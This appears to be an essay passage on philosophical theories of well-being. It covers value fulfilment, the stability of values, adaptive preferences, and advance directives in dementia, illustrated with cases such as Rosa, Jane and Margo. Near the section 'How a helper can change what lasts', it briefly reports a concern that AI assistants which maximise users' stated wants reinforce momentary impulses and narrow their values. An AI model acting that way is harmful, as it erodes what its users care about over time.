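Bob does best by splitting his effort evenly between work and family, although he then does less well at work than he could, because each extra unit of effort in either adds less than the one before. Going from 15 units of work to 16 adds only about 0.13 to his fulfilment, while the first unit he gives his family adds 1. Even if fulfilment from family counted twice as much, he would do best to give his family about 13 of his 16 units.

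Balance is better for Bob here because fulfilment rises with the square root of effort. If it rose in proportion to effort, every split would give him 16. If it rose faster than effort, he would do best to pick one value and drop the other. This may be true of an Olympic swimmer, who gets much less than half as far on half the training. A helper therefore has to ask what extra effort would bring this person, and can't assume that balance is better.

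The formula is only an illustration. Tiberius's theory offers no such measure and wouldn't distinguish a total of 5.5 from one of 5.7. The formula also ignores the effect that abandoning his family would have on Bob's work.

A desire theorist could make the same calculation using satisfaction instead of fulfilment, and would give Bob the same advice. So the requirement that a person be able to fulfil her values together, which is the easiest of the three tests to apply, gives us no reason to prefer values to desires.

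### Jane's novels

Jane values creativity and accomplishment. She has devoted herself to writing novels, but she has no talent for it, and Tiberius stipulates that she will get nothing from it except frustration. These values may suit her perfectly well, but writing novels is a bad way for her to pursue them.

A friend who sees this can help Jane without attacking what she cares about most. Tiberius suggests that Jane might take up an art for which she has more talent, or come to see the creative side of something she is already good at. The friend could also suggest a different standard of success, such as finishing a novel that Jane's sister enjoys instead of one that a publisher buys. Tiberius thinks changes like these are usually more realistic than changes to people's basic values.

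But the friend has to know what Jane values about her novels. Tiberius notes that people value some things as means to others, as when someone runs marathons to stay fit, and value other things as a way of valuing something more abstract, as when someone values music by playing the piano. If novels are Jane's way of being creative, pottery might do just as well. But if she loves novels as Rosa loves her daughter, offering her pottery is like offering Rosa somebody else's child to be attentive to. In that case, the friend can still say that the novels will make Jane miserable, but not that something else would give her what she really wants.

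In this respect, internal criticism works better on Jane than on the grass-counter, because her own standards reveal her frustration. But it also depends on her friend being right that she has no talent, which she may not accept. It is not enough that publishers have rejected her first two books.

### How psychologists would fill in the tests

In *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius’ value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, Fabian (2022) tries to explain how people identify, refine and affirm the values that are right for them. He keeps Tiberius's idea of an appropriate value and draws on several psychological theories to show how emotions, motives and beliefs work together when someone pursues a goal.

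In *Self-Discrepancy*, Higgins (1987) distinguishes the person someone believes she is from the person she would ideally be and the person she ought to be. He also separates her own view of each from the view of someone important to her. He proposes that different gaps go with different kinds of discomfort. Jane might write because she would love to be a novelist, or because her father always said she ought to be one. If a friend knew what kind of discomfort she felt when a chapter went badly, he would have a clue about which reason moved her, and so about whether writing was really her own value.

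Fabian also uses research on what people believe they must be or do to have worth. *Contingencies of Self-Worth* argues that these beliefs motivate people but also make them vulnerable, and that trying to prove one's worth harms learning, relationships, autonomy and health. If Jane believes she is worthless unless she publishes, she may keep writing with great determination, and an observer could easily mistake that determination for a sign that the value suits her. Her friend might help her more by helping her feel that her worth depends less on publishing than by praising or criticising her chapters.

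This gives a helper better questions to ask. But the theory still needs a philosophical argument that a value free of inner conflict is good for the person, because a man content to count blades of grass might have no gaps between his actual and ideal selves.

*Value fulfillment and well-being* offers some direct evidence about fulfilling values, from a diary study that followed 184 people for nine days. Those who acted on values of self-direction, which concern thinking and choosing for oneself, reported more positive well-being the next day, and those who acted on hedonistic values reported less negative well-being. This fits the idea that living up to one's values helps, as well as having them. But the study treats well-being as something separate that fulfilment might predict, so it can't show that well-being consists in fulfilment. Nine days is also too short to reveal whether someone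 has the wrong values, since Emily's first week may have gone very well.

### Values that change when a person gets what she wanted

Shogenji offers another way to find errors about ends without an outside standard. On his theory, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is then aware of match the conditions she then values. Her values can change, sometimes because she got what she wanted.

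He compares two lives that someone now values equally. In one she becomes a modestly successful musician, and in the other she has enough money to live in idleness and indulgence. If she chooses music, she will come to value it more, partly because the people around her will value it too. If she chooses idleness, she will gradually run out of new pleasures and get bored.

Whichever life she ends up living, she may judge it to be the better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that as a musician she would rate music at 8 and idleness at 1. As an idler she would rate idleness at 4 and music at 2, because she would have come to hate discipline. Shogenji proposes judging each life by the values she would have while living it, a measure he calls simulated well-being. Music then scores 8 and idleness scores 4, and even as an idler she can see this if she imagines how she would feel as a musician.

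He calls a person's values defective if she will regret attaining what she values. By regret he means only that some other life open to her has greater simulated well-being, so she could regret her choice in this sense without feeling sorry about it. The advice that follows is to choose conditions that will lead her to value the life she ends up with.

But the 8 and the 4 come from different sets of values, so they may not be on the same scale. Shogenji accepts this to some extent. He thinks a musician's life and a philosopher's life may be good in such different ways that neither is better, and that the person can then choose either without regret. The comparison with idleness seems clearer because the idler is dissatisfied by her own standards. If she were a contented idler or grass-counter, it would be much less clear that Shogenji could say she had made a mistake.

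The billionaire's pill is also acceptable under Shogenji's theory if the new life matches the new desires well enough. He would not count this against the theory, because he gives no weight to intuitive judgments about imaginary cases when choosing between theories. Someone who does give them weight will see that his theory allows for errors about ends in a way that makes it easy to correct them in the wrong direction. He even suggests that when the future is uncertain, people may do well to keep their values easy to change.

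The most important feature of his theory for the argument from error is its broad use of "value", which covers any favourable attitude, including desiring and enjoying as well as believing something to be good. Rosa values cigarettes in this sense. If his account of defective values is right, it applies to desires too, so Tiberius can't claim that only values in her fuller sense allow for mistakes about what to aim at.

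Rosa's brother could use Shogenji's test to compare the flats by asking how satisfied she would be in each, judged by the values she would have there. In the flat near the school, she might come to care more and more about the walk there with her daughter. In the cheap one, she might get used to seeing less of her daughter and come to value quiet evenings and money in the bank. If she would be very satisfied in both, the test would not help him choose, even though she values being an attentive mother now.

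## Whether stable and emotionally entrenched attitudes deserve more weight

Even if Rosa could be satisfied in either flat, her brother may feel that being an attentive mother should count for more than a taste for quiet evenings she might acquire next year. She has cared about her daughter for eight years, and most of what makes Rosa happy or miserable involves the girl. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius says that values typically have "greater stability than mere preferences" and are emotionally entrenched in ways that desires might not be.

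People often call stable and emotionally entrenched attitudes deep. They may mean that an attitude has lasted a long time, that reasons don't change it, or that it is tied to many of the person's emotions. These features often occur together, but not always. A man who has taken two sugars in his tea for forty years may give them up without regret when his dentist mentions it. Someone who became terrified of flying last week may stay terrified however many accident statistics they see. A father's love for his two-day-old daughter is new, but most of his hopes and fears are already about her.

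### Why a helper might care about depth

How long an attitude will last matters because much of what a helper arranges takes time to benefit the person. A two-year lease near the school is worth signing for Rosa's sake only if she will still care about the school run next year. Duration matters more directly on Tiberius's theory, since a person fulfils a value only while she still thinks it matters. Either way, the brother needs to know how long the attitude will last. How long it has already lasted is usually good evidence, but a nine-year-old who has loved dinosaurs since she was three will probably lose interest soon.

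Resistance to reasons is harder to interpret. Rosa may have heard many good arguments for working longer hours and still have decided that her daughter came first, in which case her attitude has held up against opposing reasons. But an attitude can also resist reasons because it doesn't respond to them at all, like the fear of flying, and a helper may not be able to tell the difference. Either way, persuasion will probably fail. Tiberius says that if Jane, the novelist without talent, is never going to give up her dream, a long campaign to talk her out of it might do no good. Her resistance limits what a friend can achieve, but it doesn't make writing novels any better for her.

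Emotional ties matter because frustrating an attitude hurts a person more when more of their feelings depend on it. If Rosa misses her daughter's concert, she is disappointed that evening, guilty the next morning, and envious when other parents talk about it.

Her brother can take all of this into account without giving entrenched attitudes any special weight. Suppose her wish to hear the concert has a strength of 6, her wish not to let her daughter down 4, and her wish to share the evening with the other parents 2. Missing the concert frustrates all three, so a desire theorist adds them up and gets 12. If the brother then doubles that total because motherhood is entrenched, he counts the guilt and the envy twice. Duration needs no extra weight either, because a longing that Rosa feels every day for two years is already counted every day.

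Anyone who gives entrenched attitudes extra weight therefore has to say that they matter beyond the satisfaction and frustration they bring. One might say that acting on these attitudes serves Rosa herself in a way that satisfying a passing want does not. Raibley's requirement that people stably identify with their values partly reflects this idea, which is attractive in the case of the diner who craves ketchup. But the idea assumes that a person's lasting attitudes are a good guide to what she is better off having.

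### Do values outlast preferences?

One reason to expect stable and emotionally entrenched attitudes to deserve more weight is that a preference between two options depends on a person's beliefs and the available options as well as her values. If Rosa learned that the cheap flat was an hour from the school, she might reverse her ranking without changing her values.

Psychologists have tracked people's values for years, mostly with Shalom Schwartz's list, which includes security, achievement, hedonism and benevolence. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. It compared how each person ranked nine values at the beginning and at the end. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, where 1 means the order was the same and 0 means the two orders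 were unrelated. Baby boomers averaged 0.64 and millennials 0.48, and individuals ranged from an identical order to an almost exact reversal.

Leijen and colleagues also asked, for each value, whether the people who cared about it most in 2008 still did in 2020. The correlation between the two years averaged only 0.44 across values, but the average was already down to 0.53 after a single year. If values had been drifting steadily, another eleven years should have lowered it much further, so a good part of the apparent change is probably noise in people's answers.

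The values people care about most also seem to be the most stable. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. Participants repeatedly picked the most and least important of five values. The correlation between the two surveys averaged 0.55 for values, compared with 0.75 for personality traits such as sociability. But near the top of the range of importance, the average for values was 0.77. For the value of having power through wealth, the correlation rose from 0.25 near the bottom of the range to 0.92 near the top. Caring for others and being dependable didn't follow this pattern. Fewer than four in ten original participants completed both surveys, and they were older than those who dropped out, which may have made values look more stable than they are.

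Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, conclude from two long-running German studies that values continue to develop in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. There is little other evidence. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful of studies that have followed adults' values over time, most for three years or less.

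These results suggest that values are fairly stable, but not that they are more stable than preferences, because none of these studies tracked preferences in the same way. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied both, but in separate groups and with different measures. They asked 2,717 people to rate the importance of ten values, and another 7,130 to name their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. Some people in each group also reported what had been true of them ten years earlier, while the rest predicted what would be true ten years later. We can't compare a shift on a rating scale with a count of changed favourites, so we still don't know whether values or preferences last longer.

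### Whether people can foresee their own changes

Quoidbach and colleagues found that people expected their values, favourites and personality to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered theirs having changed. In a smaller study of 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another said they would pay only $80 to see, within the coming week, the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. If people do underestimate how much they will change, a helper shouldn't rely too heavily on someone's assurance that she will always want something.

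Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the finding relies on people's memories of themselves instead of data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues could check those memories only for personality, using a separate study that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The correlation between the two tests was 0.52. People's current personality correlated 0.51 with the one they remembered and 0.65 with the one they predicted. So people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. Nobody has shown the same for the values that Quoidbach and colleagues studied.

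Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, to the study of favourites. Suppose each of someone's five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she makes no mistake if she answers "the same" five times, even though there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will change. This seems a good objection to that study, but it doesn't apply to a version in which 1,163 people said how much they had changed or would change as a person, and the same gap appeared.

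Some predictions of stability may also be correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open and extraverted but didn't expect to change further, which fits what researchers know about how these traits develop with age. But *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) found that people underestimate how much traits change. The 887 Americans surveyed rated personality traits as changing less over a lifetime than nearly everything else on a list, while data on 166,971 people showed that traits change about as much as things like self-esteem and income, and often more. Both studies are about traits, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people predict their values.

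### What seriously ill people want

Medical researchers have repeatedly asked patients what care they would want near death. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70 per cent of preferences were stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

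The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different studies and measure stability differently. Murali and colleagues counted patients as unstable if they changed even once. Among the better studies, instability was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. Some of this increase follows from the definition. If patients each have a 10 per cent chance of changing their answer every time they are asked again, 10 per cent of them will count as unstable after one follow-up and 47 per cent after six.

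More awkwardly for Tiberius, Murali and colleagues found that broad goals, such as living longer or being comfortable, were no more stable than preferences about particular treatments. If those goals are close to what she means by values, values were no more stable than preferences. But this mostly compares different studies of different patients, and *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found only four studies of general goals. Some goals may also be more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, which followed frail older patients for 24 weeks, 61 per cent kept the same view of how important it was to extend life, and 86 per cent of how important it was to be comfortable. A patient can reasonably change her mind about living longer when she learns what the extra months would be like.

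In *Same, same, but different?*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) looked at people's reasons as well as their choices. They asked 52 mostly older Swedes to pick and rank the ten most important of 37 cards naming things that might matter at the end of life, such as being free of pain. When the participants repeated this 5.5 to 12 months later, a median of 60 per cent of their choices recurred, compared with about 27 per cent expected from picking at random. Participants could also write their own cards. One person's top choice was having a teddy bear there in the first interview and being entitled to euthanasia in the second.

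When Eneslätt and colleagues examined twelve participants closely, their underlying values and reasoning seemed steadier than their rankings. This is the most direct support for the idea that people's values outlast their preferences, but it depends on how the researchers interpreted a few volunteers' explanations. The finding still gives Rosa's brother some reason to ask why she ranks the flats as she does, since her reasons may last longer than her ranking.

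### Lasting attitudes that do harm

Anorexia nervosa shows how badly a helper could go wrong by giving an attitude more weight just because it is deeply held. *Competence to Refuse Treatment in Anorexia Nervosa* (Tan, Hope and Stewart, 2003) reports interviews with ten young women who had the illness. They generally did well on a standard test of the ability to make treatment decisions, so they understood their illness and could reason about it. But being thin mattered more to some of them than almost anything else, including staying alive.

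A person's attachment to being thin can last for years and survive the arguments of everyone who loves her. She may also feel fear, pride or guilt at nearly every meal. If stable and emotionally entrenched attitudes deserved more weight, her family would have a strong reason to help her stay thin. Tiberius avoids this result because the value of thinness competes with health and with life itself, without which she can't fulfil any value. Emotional entrenchment makes her situation worse, because the more her feelings depend on being thin, the less she can care about anything else.

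Some patients with anorexia describe the illness as an intruder, and a family might conclude that the wish to be thin isn't really the patient's own. Others describe it as part of who they are. How long a patient has been ill doesn't show whether the wish is her own, since someone who fell ill at twelve has never had an adult outlook without the illness. But how entrenched the wish is still matters to how her family should treat her. Even if they are right that she must eat, eating will terrify her, and they need to help her with the terror as well as the food.

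Attitudes can also last because a person's situation never changes. Philosophers often discuss a contented slave who has come to want nothing more than his master's approval, and whose joys and fears, after forty years, all depend on it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive. People form them by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasts this with learning from experience. Someone who has tried both town and country life and prefers the town will probably still prefer it when he is free to live in either, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse once the person has more options.

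If Elster is right, we learn very little from the man's forty years of contentment in slavery, because he had no other options in any of those years. A helper learns more by seeing whether he stays content once he has other options. Even this test isn't conclusive, since a freed man might be so used to obeying that he can't bear to decide anything for himself. His attitude wouldn't be good for him just because it had outlasted its cause.

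In *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that oppressed people have no values of their own. For her, an attitude is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably change it in better ones. A woman who eats last and least in her household may know that she needs more food, but accept less to keep the goodwill of people she depends on too much to leave. In that case, her choice is stable because she remains dependent on them. A helper who lectures her on self-respect has misunderstood her, and would do better to ask what would let her eat more without losing that goodwill.

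### Changes of heart

A sudden change can also be an improvement. Emily was right to leave her doctorate on impulse. Or imagine a father who hasn't spoken to his son for twenty years because he disapproves of the person his son married. No argument has changed his mind, and the grudge has spoiled every family Christmas. Then he hears that his son is in hospital, and he drops the grudge in an afternoon. Nobody who cared about him would tell him to wait and see whether the forgiveness lasts.

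*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) discusses how AI systems and institutions should represent what people value. It draws on earlier philosophy for a way to judge changes in values that doesn't depend on time. A new value may improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission in it. The father, for example, had left out how much he would mind losing his son. The test is less useful when someone swaps one enthusiasm for another and neither corrects the other.

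Some changes replace the standard a person would use to judge them. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is having a child. Tiberius agrees that parents' values "change profoundly" and adds that many people could have had equally good lives without children.

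Suppose that before Rosa had her daughter, she had loved travelling for ten years and asked her brother whether she should have a baby. Her most stable values would have counted against it then, but in favour of it once she was a mother. Looking for the more deeply held attitude doesn't help, because each is deeply held at the time she holds it. Paul suggests that people can choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. Rosa's brother could ask her that, but he couldn't answer it for her.

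### Ten years against one month

Suppose that for ten years Rosa has valued her nursing career at a strength of 6. A month ago, during her illness, she stopped caring about it and began to value a slower life without a career, at a strength of 8. The hospital has offered either to keep her job open or to pay her to leave, and it needs an answer on a day when she can't discuss it. Her brother could weigh the two values in several ways.

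| Rule | Keep the job | Leave | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only present values | 0 | 8 | Leave |
| Count each value equally, whenever she held it | 6 | 8 | Leave |
| Multiply strength by months held | 6 × 120 = 720 | 8 × 1 = 8 | Keep |

If only present values count, the answer depends on when the letter arrives. Five weeks earlier, the same rule would have required him to keep the job, and it will require that again if her old feelings return the day after he has replied. The rule also lets a helper justify almost anything by first changing the person's mind.

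Counting each value equally gives the same result here, but it wouldn't if the new value had a strength of 5. Rosa would then stay in a job she no longer cares about at all. The rule also ignores whether she has held a value for a month or a decade, so two brief enthusiasms with a strength of 4 each could together outweigh the career.

Weighting by duration is the worst of the three because it makes changing one's mind almost impossible. Rosa would have to value the slower life for seven and a half years before it counted as much as her career. If the father's forgiveness were as strong as his grudge had been, it would take twenty years to count as much.

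Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value, with weights that needn't match how long each self lasts. One of his reasons for including past selves is that they may have made sacrifices from which the present self benefits. If Rosa worked nights for years to qualify, that might give her some reason not to throw the career away, but it sounds more like a debt to her younger self than a benefit to her now. Krister Bykvist, by contrast, argues in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) that when we compare lives, we should ignore how a person would have felt about a life if she had never led it. For a helper, this leads to much the same test as Shogenji's, which judges each life by the values Rosa would have in it.

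Suppose the decision will shape her next 60 months. If the new value lasts, leaving is worth 8 × 60 = 480. If it fades and the old one returns, keeping the job is worth 6 × 60 = 360. Assume that the wrong choice is worth nothing. Leaving is then the better choice if the new value has more than about a 43 per cent chance of lasting. Her love of nursing survived ten years of night shifts, but the wish to stop appeared during an illness and may pass with it. If her brother thinks the new value has a 30 per cent chance of lasting, he should keep the job open.

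The ten years matter in this calculation only as evidence of what Rosa will care about later, which seems right. But the calculation has a weakness because his reply may affect the odds, just as his choice of flat may affect what Rosa comes to value. He would do better to ask the hospital for six months' unpaid leave.

### How a helper can change what lasts

A helper's small, everyday choices can also affect which attitudes last. People who come to depend on AI assistants may drift from the many things they originally cared about towards a few thin aims that are easy to optimise. Edelman and colleagues call this "value collapse", a term they take from earlier work. An assistant that maximises whatever its users say they want will reinforce momentary impulses, even ones they would later reject.

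Rosa's brother could do this without a computer. Suppose he always spends her good hour on whatever she wants most at the time. Her wish to watch a television serial has a strength of 7 and her wish to see her daughter has a strength of 6, so he puts on the serial. Suppose each week the attitude he serves grows by 5 per cent and the one he neglects shrinks by 5 per cent. After ten weeks, the serial is at 11.4 and the visits are at 3.6. He has never overruled her, and if he now checks what she cares about, he will find a strong, steady liking for the serial and conclude that he has been right all along.

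Nobody has shown that this happens at anything like that rate. Edelman and colleagues argue that the danger exists but don't test for it. Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value may strengthen it, which would help explain why important values last, but their surveys didn't test that either. People also get bored with television, and Rosa might miss her daughter more each week. Still, an attitude's stability is poor evidence that the brother chose well if his own choices may have made it stable.

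Edelman and colleagues want assistants to serve near-term goals without weakening the person's other values. If a user asks for help with healthy living, for example, the assistant might find out whether she wants better test results or the energy to enjoy being active. They also warn that a system trying to infer people's "true" values may project arbitrary interpretations onto their behaviour. Rosa's brother runs the same risk if he decides that she can't really like the serial that much. But he can keep a couple of her daughter's visits each week even when Rosa would prefer the serial, so that she still cares about both when she is well enough to choose between them.

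## When past values and present desires conflict

Rosa will probably recover, so her brother can leave some decisions until she can make them herself. But people usually don't recover from dementia, the lasting loss of memory and reasoning caused by Alzheimer's disease and some other illnesses. A woman with dementia may lose interest in what she used to value but still want things every day, and acting on her old values can mean doing the opposite of what she wants now.

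Philosophers usually discuss this problem through Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and didn't seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while she was still fully competent, had signed an advance directive telling doctors not to give her life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia. It might kill her if untreated, but antibiotics would probably cure it.

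### Dworkin's case for the earlier values

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are interests in having what one values become a reality, such as a parent's interest in her child doing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. There is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she loved as a child if she would no longer enjoy them. But on Dworkin's view, it makes sense to look after a beautiful wooden boat for the sake of the sailor who cared about it, even after he has died.

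He uses this distinction to argue that it would be best for someone like Margo to die. As Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Margo's directive expresses a critical interest in not ending her life with dementia.
2. Critical interests matter more to a person's well-being than experiential interests.
3. Satisfying a critical interest can benefit a person even if she has stopped caring about it and will never feel the benefit.
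4. Margo can no longer form critical interests, so her love of painting and any wish to go on living are only experiential.
5. So it is best for Margo to go without the antibiotics.

Dworkin defends the third premise by saying that we should judge a life as a whole. We care about the last stage of someone's life partly because of how it affects the rest, as we might care about the last scene of a play. He suggests, for example, that it may be better for a patient who has fought against hopeless odds all her life to fight death to the end, even when she is unconscious.

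Dworkin had already given a separate argument, from respect, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). We usually let competent adults make choices that we think are bad for them. Dworkin thinks this is because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own convictions. He finds this a better explanation than the idea that people generally know their own interests best, because we also defer to people who knowingly act against their interests, like a smoker who would rather not smoke, or a patient who refuses treatment so that someone else can have it. On this view, someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life by her convictions, so her pleas don't count as exercises of autonomy, whereas the directive she wrote earlier does.

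Dworkin tests this idea, which he calls precedent autonomy, on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. Suppose the man needs blood to survive and, while in his right mind, pleads for it. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident he will be appalled tomorrow. Suppose instead that an accident has temporarily deranged him, and he asks for blood but will be appalled once he recovers. In this case, Dworkin thinks giving it to him would violate his autonomy. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin concludes that the difference is whether he was competent when he asked.

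The comparison shows that future regret isn't enough to justify refusing someone's plea, but it doesn't show that we can justify refusal without such regret. The deranged Witness will return to his convictions and have to live with what the doctors did, but Margo won't return to hers. If the Witness were going to stay deranged and contented for years, it would be much harder to feel sure that the doctors should let him die.

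On either argument, Margo's helper should refuse the antibiotics, even if she asks for them. Dworkin admits that this would outrage many people. In 1986 he allowed that there might be humane reasons to treat such a patient, but he insisted that treatment would violate the patient's autonomy. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he holds that ignoring the directive would be crueler than following it.

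The argument from autonomy applies to fewer people than one might expect, because Dworkin requires an actual past decision about the circumstances the patient is now in. If Margo had signed nothing but had been the kind of person who would have hated the idea of dementia, her helper couldn't appeal to precedent autonomy. Even a signed directive may be unclear. When Margo wrote "life-saving treatment", she may have been thinking of ventilators and surgery, not a week of pills. Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, supports a general policy of enforcing directives. But where one is vague, he would let the patient's proxy make a fresh judgment about her life as a whole, including what her character since the dementia adds to it.

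### Dresser's objection

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that helpers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if the patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She would often favor treating a patient like Margo. One of her reasons is that people can't know in advance how dementia will change what they value and enjoy. Margo may have pictured the constant fear and confusion that many patients do suffer, rather than contented afternoons of painting.

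That objection wouldn't apply if Margo had been well informed. Hawkins describes such a patient, Rupina, who knew that some people with dementia are happy but disliked the thought of her life ending that way. She is now mostly happy and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying.

More basically, Dresser argues that a helper's decision can affect only the present and the future. It may be a pity that Margo's earlier wish goes unfulfilled, but letting her die now won't improve any of the years in which she held it. Dworkin would reply that looking after the boat can still be good for the dead sailor. So he and Dresser disagree about the third premise, that satisfying a value can benefit someone who no longer holds it.

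Hawkins also rejects that premise. In her example, Fariya spends years writing poetry and wants above all to publish it. She then decides to become a literary critic and stops caring about her poems. Critics in her world don't take published poets seriously, so she now feels lucky that nobody printed them. A friend who got a good publisher to print them would harm her. It would be odd for him even to weigh her old ambition against her new one, because the old one no longer affects what is good for her.

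Dworkin could answer that Fariya changed her mind, whereas Margo lost the ability to do so. *Remaining True to Ourselves* defends a view of this kind, the Revision Model. On this view, we should ordinarily go by a person's current values because they are her latest revision of her earlier ones. But someone who can no longer reconsider her earlier values hasn't revised them, so what is good for her may still depend on them. Margo forgot that she had ever objected to life with dementia, but she never decided that it was acceptable.

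This difference between the two women is real, but it doesn't always matter to their well-being. Suppose the father who refused to speak to his son for twenty years never forgives him, but develops dementia, forgets the grudge, and is delighted whenever his son visits. He hasn't revised his values, yet a nurse who turned the son away for the father's own good would be making a mistake. A defender of the Revision Model could say that the grudge was never good for him. That may be true, but then we need a way to tell which forgotten values were good for the person, and we can't tell that from the fact that she never revised them.

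The comparison with a play doesn't support the third premise either. Hawkins argues that improving a life as a whole, in Dworkin's sense, is never by itself a reason to do something for the person's benefit. Cutting a weak last scene may improve a play without any loss to its characters, but if Margo's life ended years earlier, she would lose time that she would have enjoyed. Rupina also differs from the usual examples of people who benefit without ever finding out, such as Parfit's stranger on the train, because she would know that she was ill and that nobody was treating her.

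Hawkins's conclusion concerns only well-being. If it is right, the antibiotics are good for Margo, but her helper might still have to withhold them out of respect for her earlier decision. Dworkin thought that care and respect both favoured letting her die. On Hawkins's view, the two may conflict. A helper who gives the antibiotics can't claim that Margo benefits from having her directive enforced, or that she has withdrawn it.

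### Is she still the same person?

Dresser also questions whether the woman who signed the directive is the same person as the woman who now has pneumonia. On one influential theory, a person continues to exist only as long as there is enough psychological continuity, for example in memory and character. If severe dementia breaks that continuity, the directive expresses somebody else's wishes. Dworkin believes that people survive even the most serious dementia, but he grants that he would have to give up many of his conclusions if they didn't.

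According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that the earlier woman can keep her authority even if the two women are different individuals. It depends on whether the later woman is still a person, meaning that she has the capacities that give someone the rights of a person. If she is, nobody else may run her life. If she isn't, the earlier woman has "something like a property right" to decide what happens to her, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. Unlike a corpse, though, Margo minds what happens to her.

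Jeff McMahan accepts that Margo is one individual throughout, but asks how much her earlier and later selves should care about each other. He thinks the special concern we normally have for our own future should weaken as psychological ties weaken. The younger Margo would then have had little reason of this kind to care about her later self, and her old interests would matter little to what is good for her now. McMahan nevertheless sides with the earlier self, because she was rational and autonomous and her part of the life was longer and more unified. He also doubts that a patient with severe dementia has a strong interest in continuing to live. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* objects that his position is inconsistent, and that such weak ties should lead him to set the directive aside.

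The objection seems right about well-being. If hardly anything connects the two stages, it is hard to see why the length of the earlier one should decide what is good for Margo now. But a helper shouldn't have to choose a theory of personal identity before calling a doctor. Most of the case for treating Margo still holds even if she is the same person, since people's interests can change completely during a single life, as Fariya's did.

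### Jaworska and what Margo still values

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts most of Dworkin's reasoning but disputes his fourth premise, that Margo can no longer form critical interests. She also disputes his claim that someone in Margo's condition has lost the capacity for autonomy.

Dworkin defines that capacity as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self. This combines two abilities, having values and putting them into practice, and dementia often damages them at different times. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still believe in helping others, or still care about her family, but be too confused to work out how to act on those values, remember what she has already done, or follow a plan from one hour to the next. Dworkin concludes that she can no longer govern herself, so her earlier values take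 priority. Jaworska thinks that having values matters most, and that a helper can do the planning for her.

Suppose Margo once prized her independence above everything and signed the directive for that reason. She has now lost interest in independence but still values her ties to her family. On Jaworska's view, these remaining values, and not only her enjoyment, give her a strong interest in staying alive. Her helper should give her the antibiotics and arrange for the family to visit.

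The verdict depends on facts about Margo that Firlik's description leaves out. He says she was happy, but she could be happy without valuing anything. Her helper would have to watch how she behaves around her painting. If she is proud of it, minds when she spoils it and wants to give it to someone, she probably values it. If she likes the colours but is just as content in front of the television, she may only enjoy it. The helper should also look for signs that she still holds some of the values that led her to sign the directive, such as shame whenever she forgets a name.

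Jaworska explains better than Dworkin why we should take people in the middle stages of dementia seriously, but the threshold she sets is less convincing. Hawkins points out that Jaworska still lets past values determine what is good for a patient once the dementia is advanced enough. So if Margo stops valuing her family but still enjoys music and her garden, her old wish to die could regain its authority, perhaps within months. Hawkins thinks living on is good for Margo at both stages because she enjoys her life at both. Jaworska moves closer to this view in later, unpublished work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, while survival is vital to the patient now, so even a patient who is no longer a person in the full sense may have a stronger claim than her former self.

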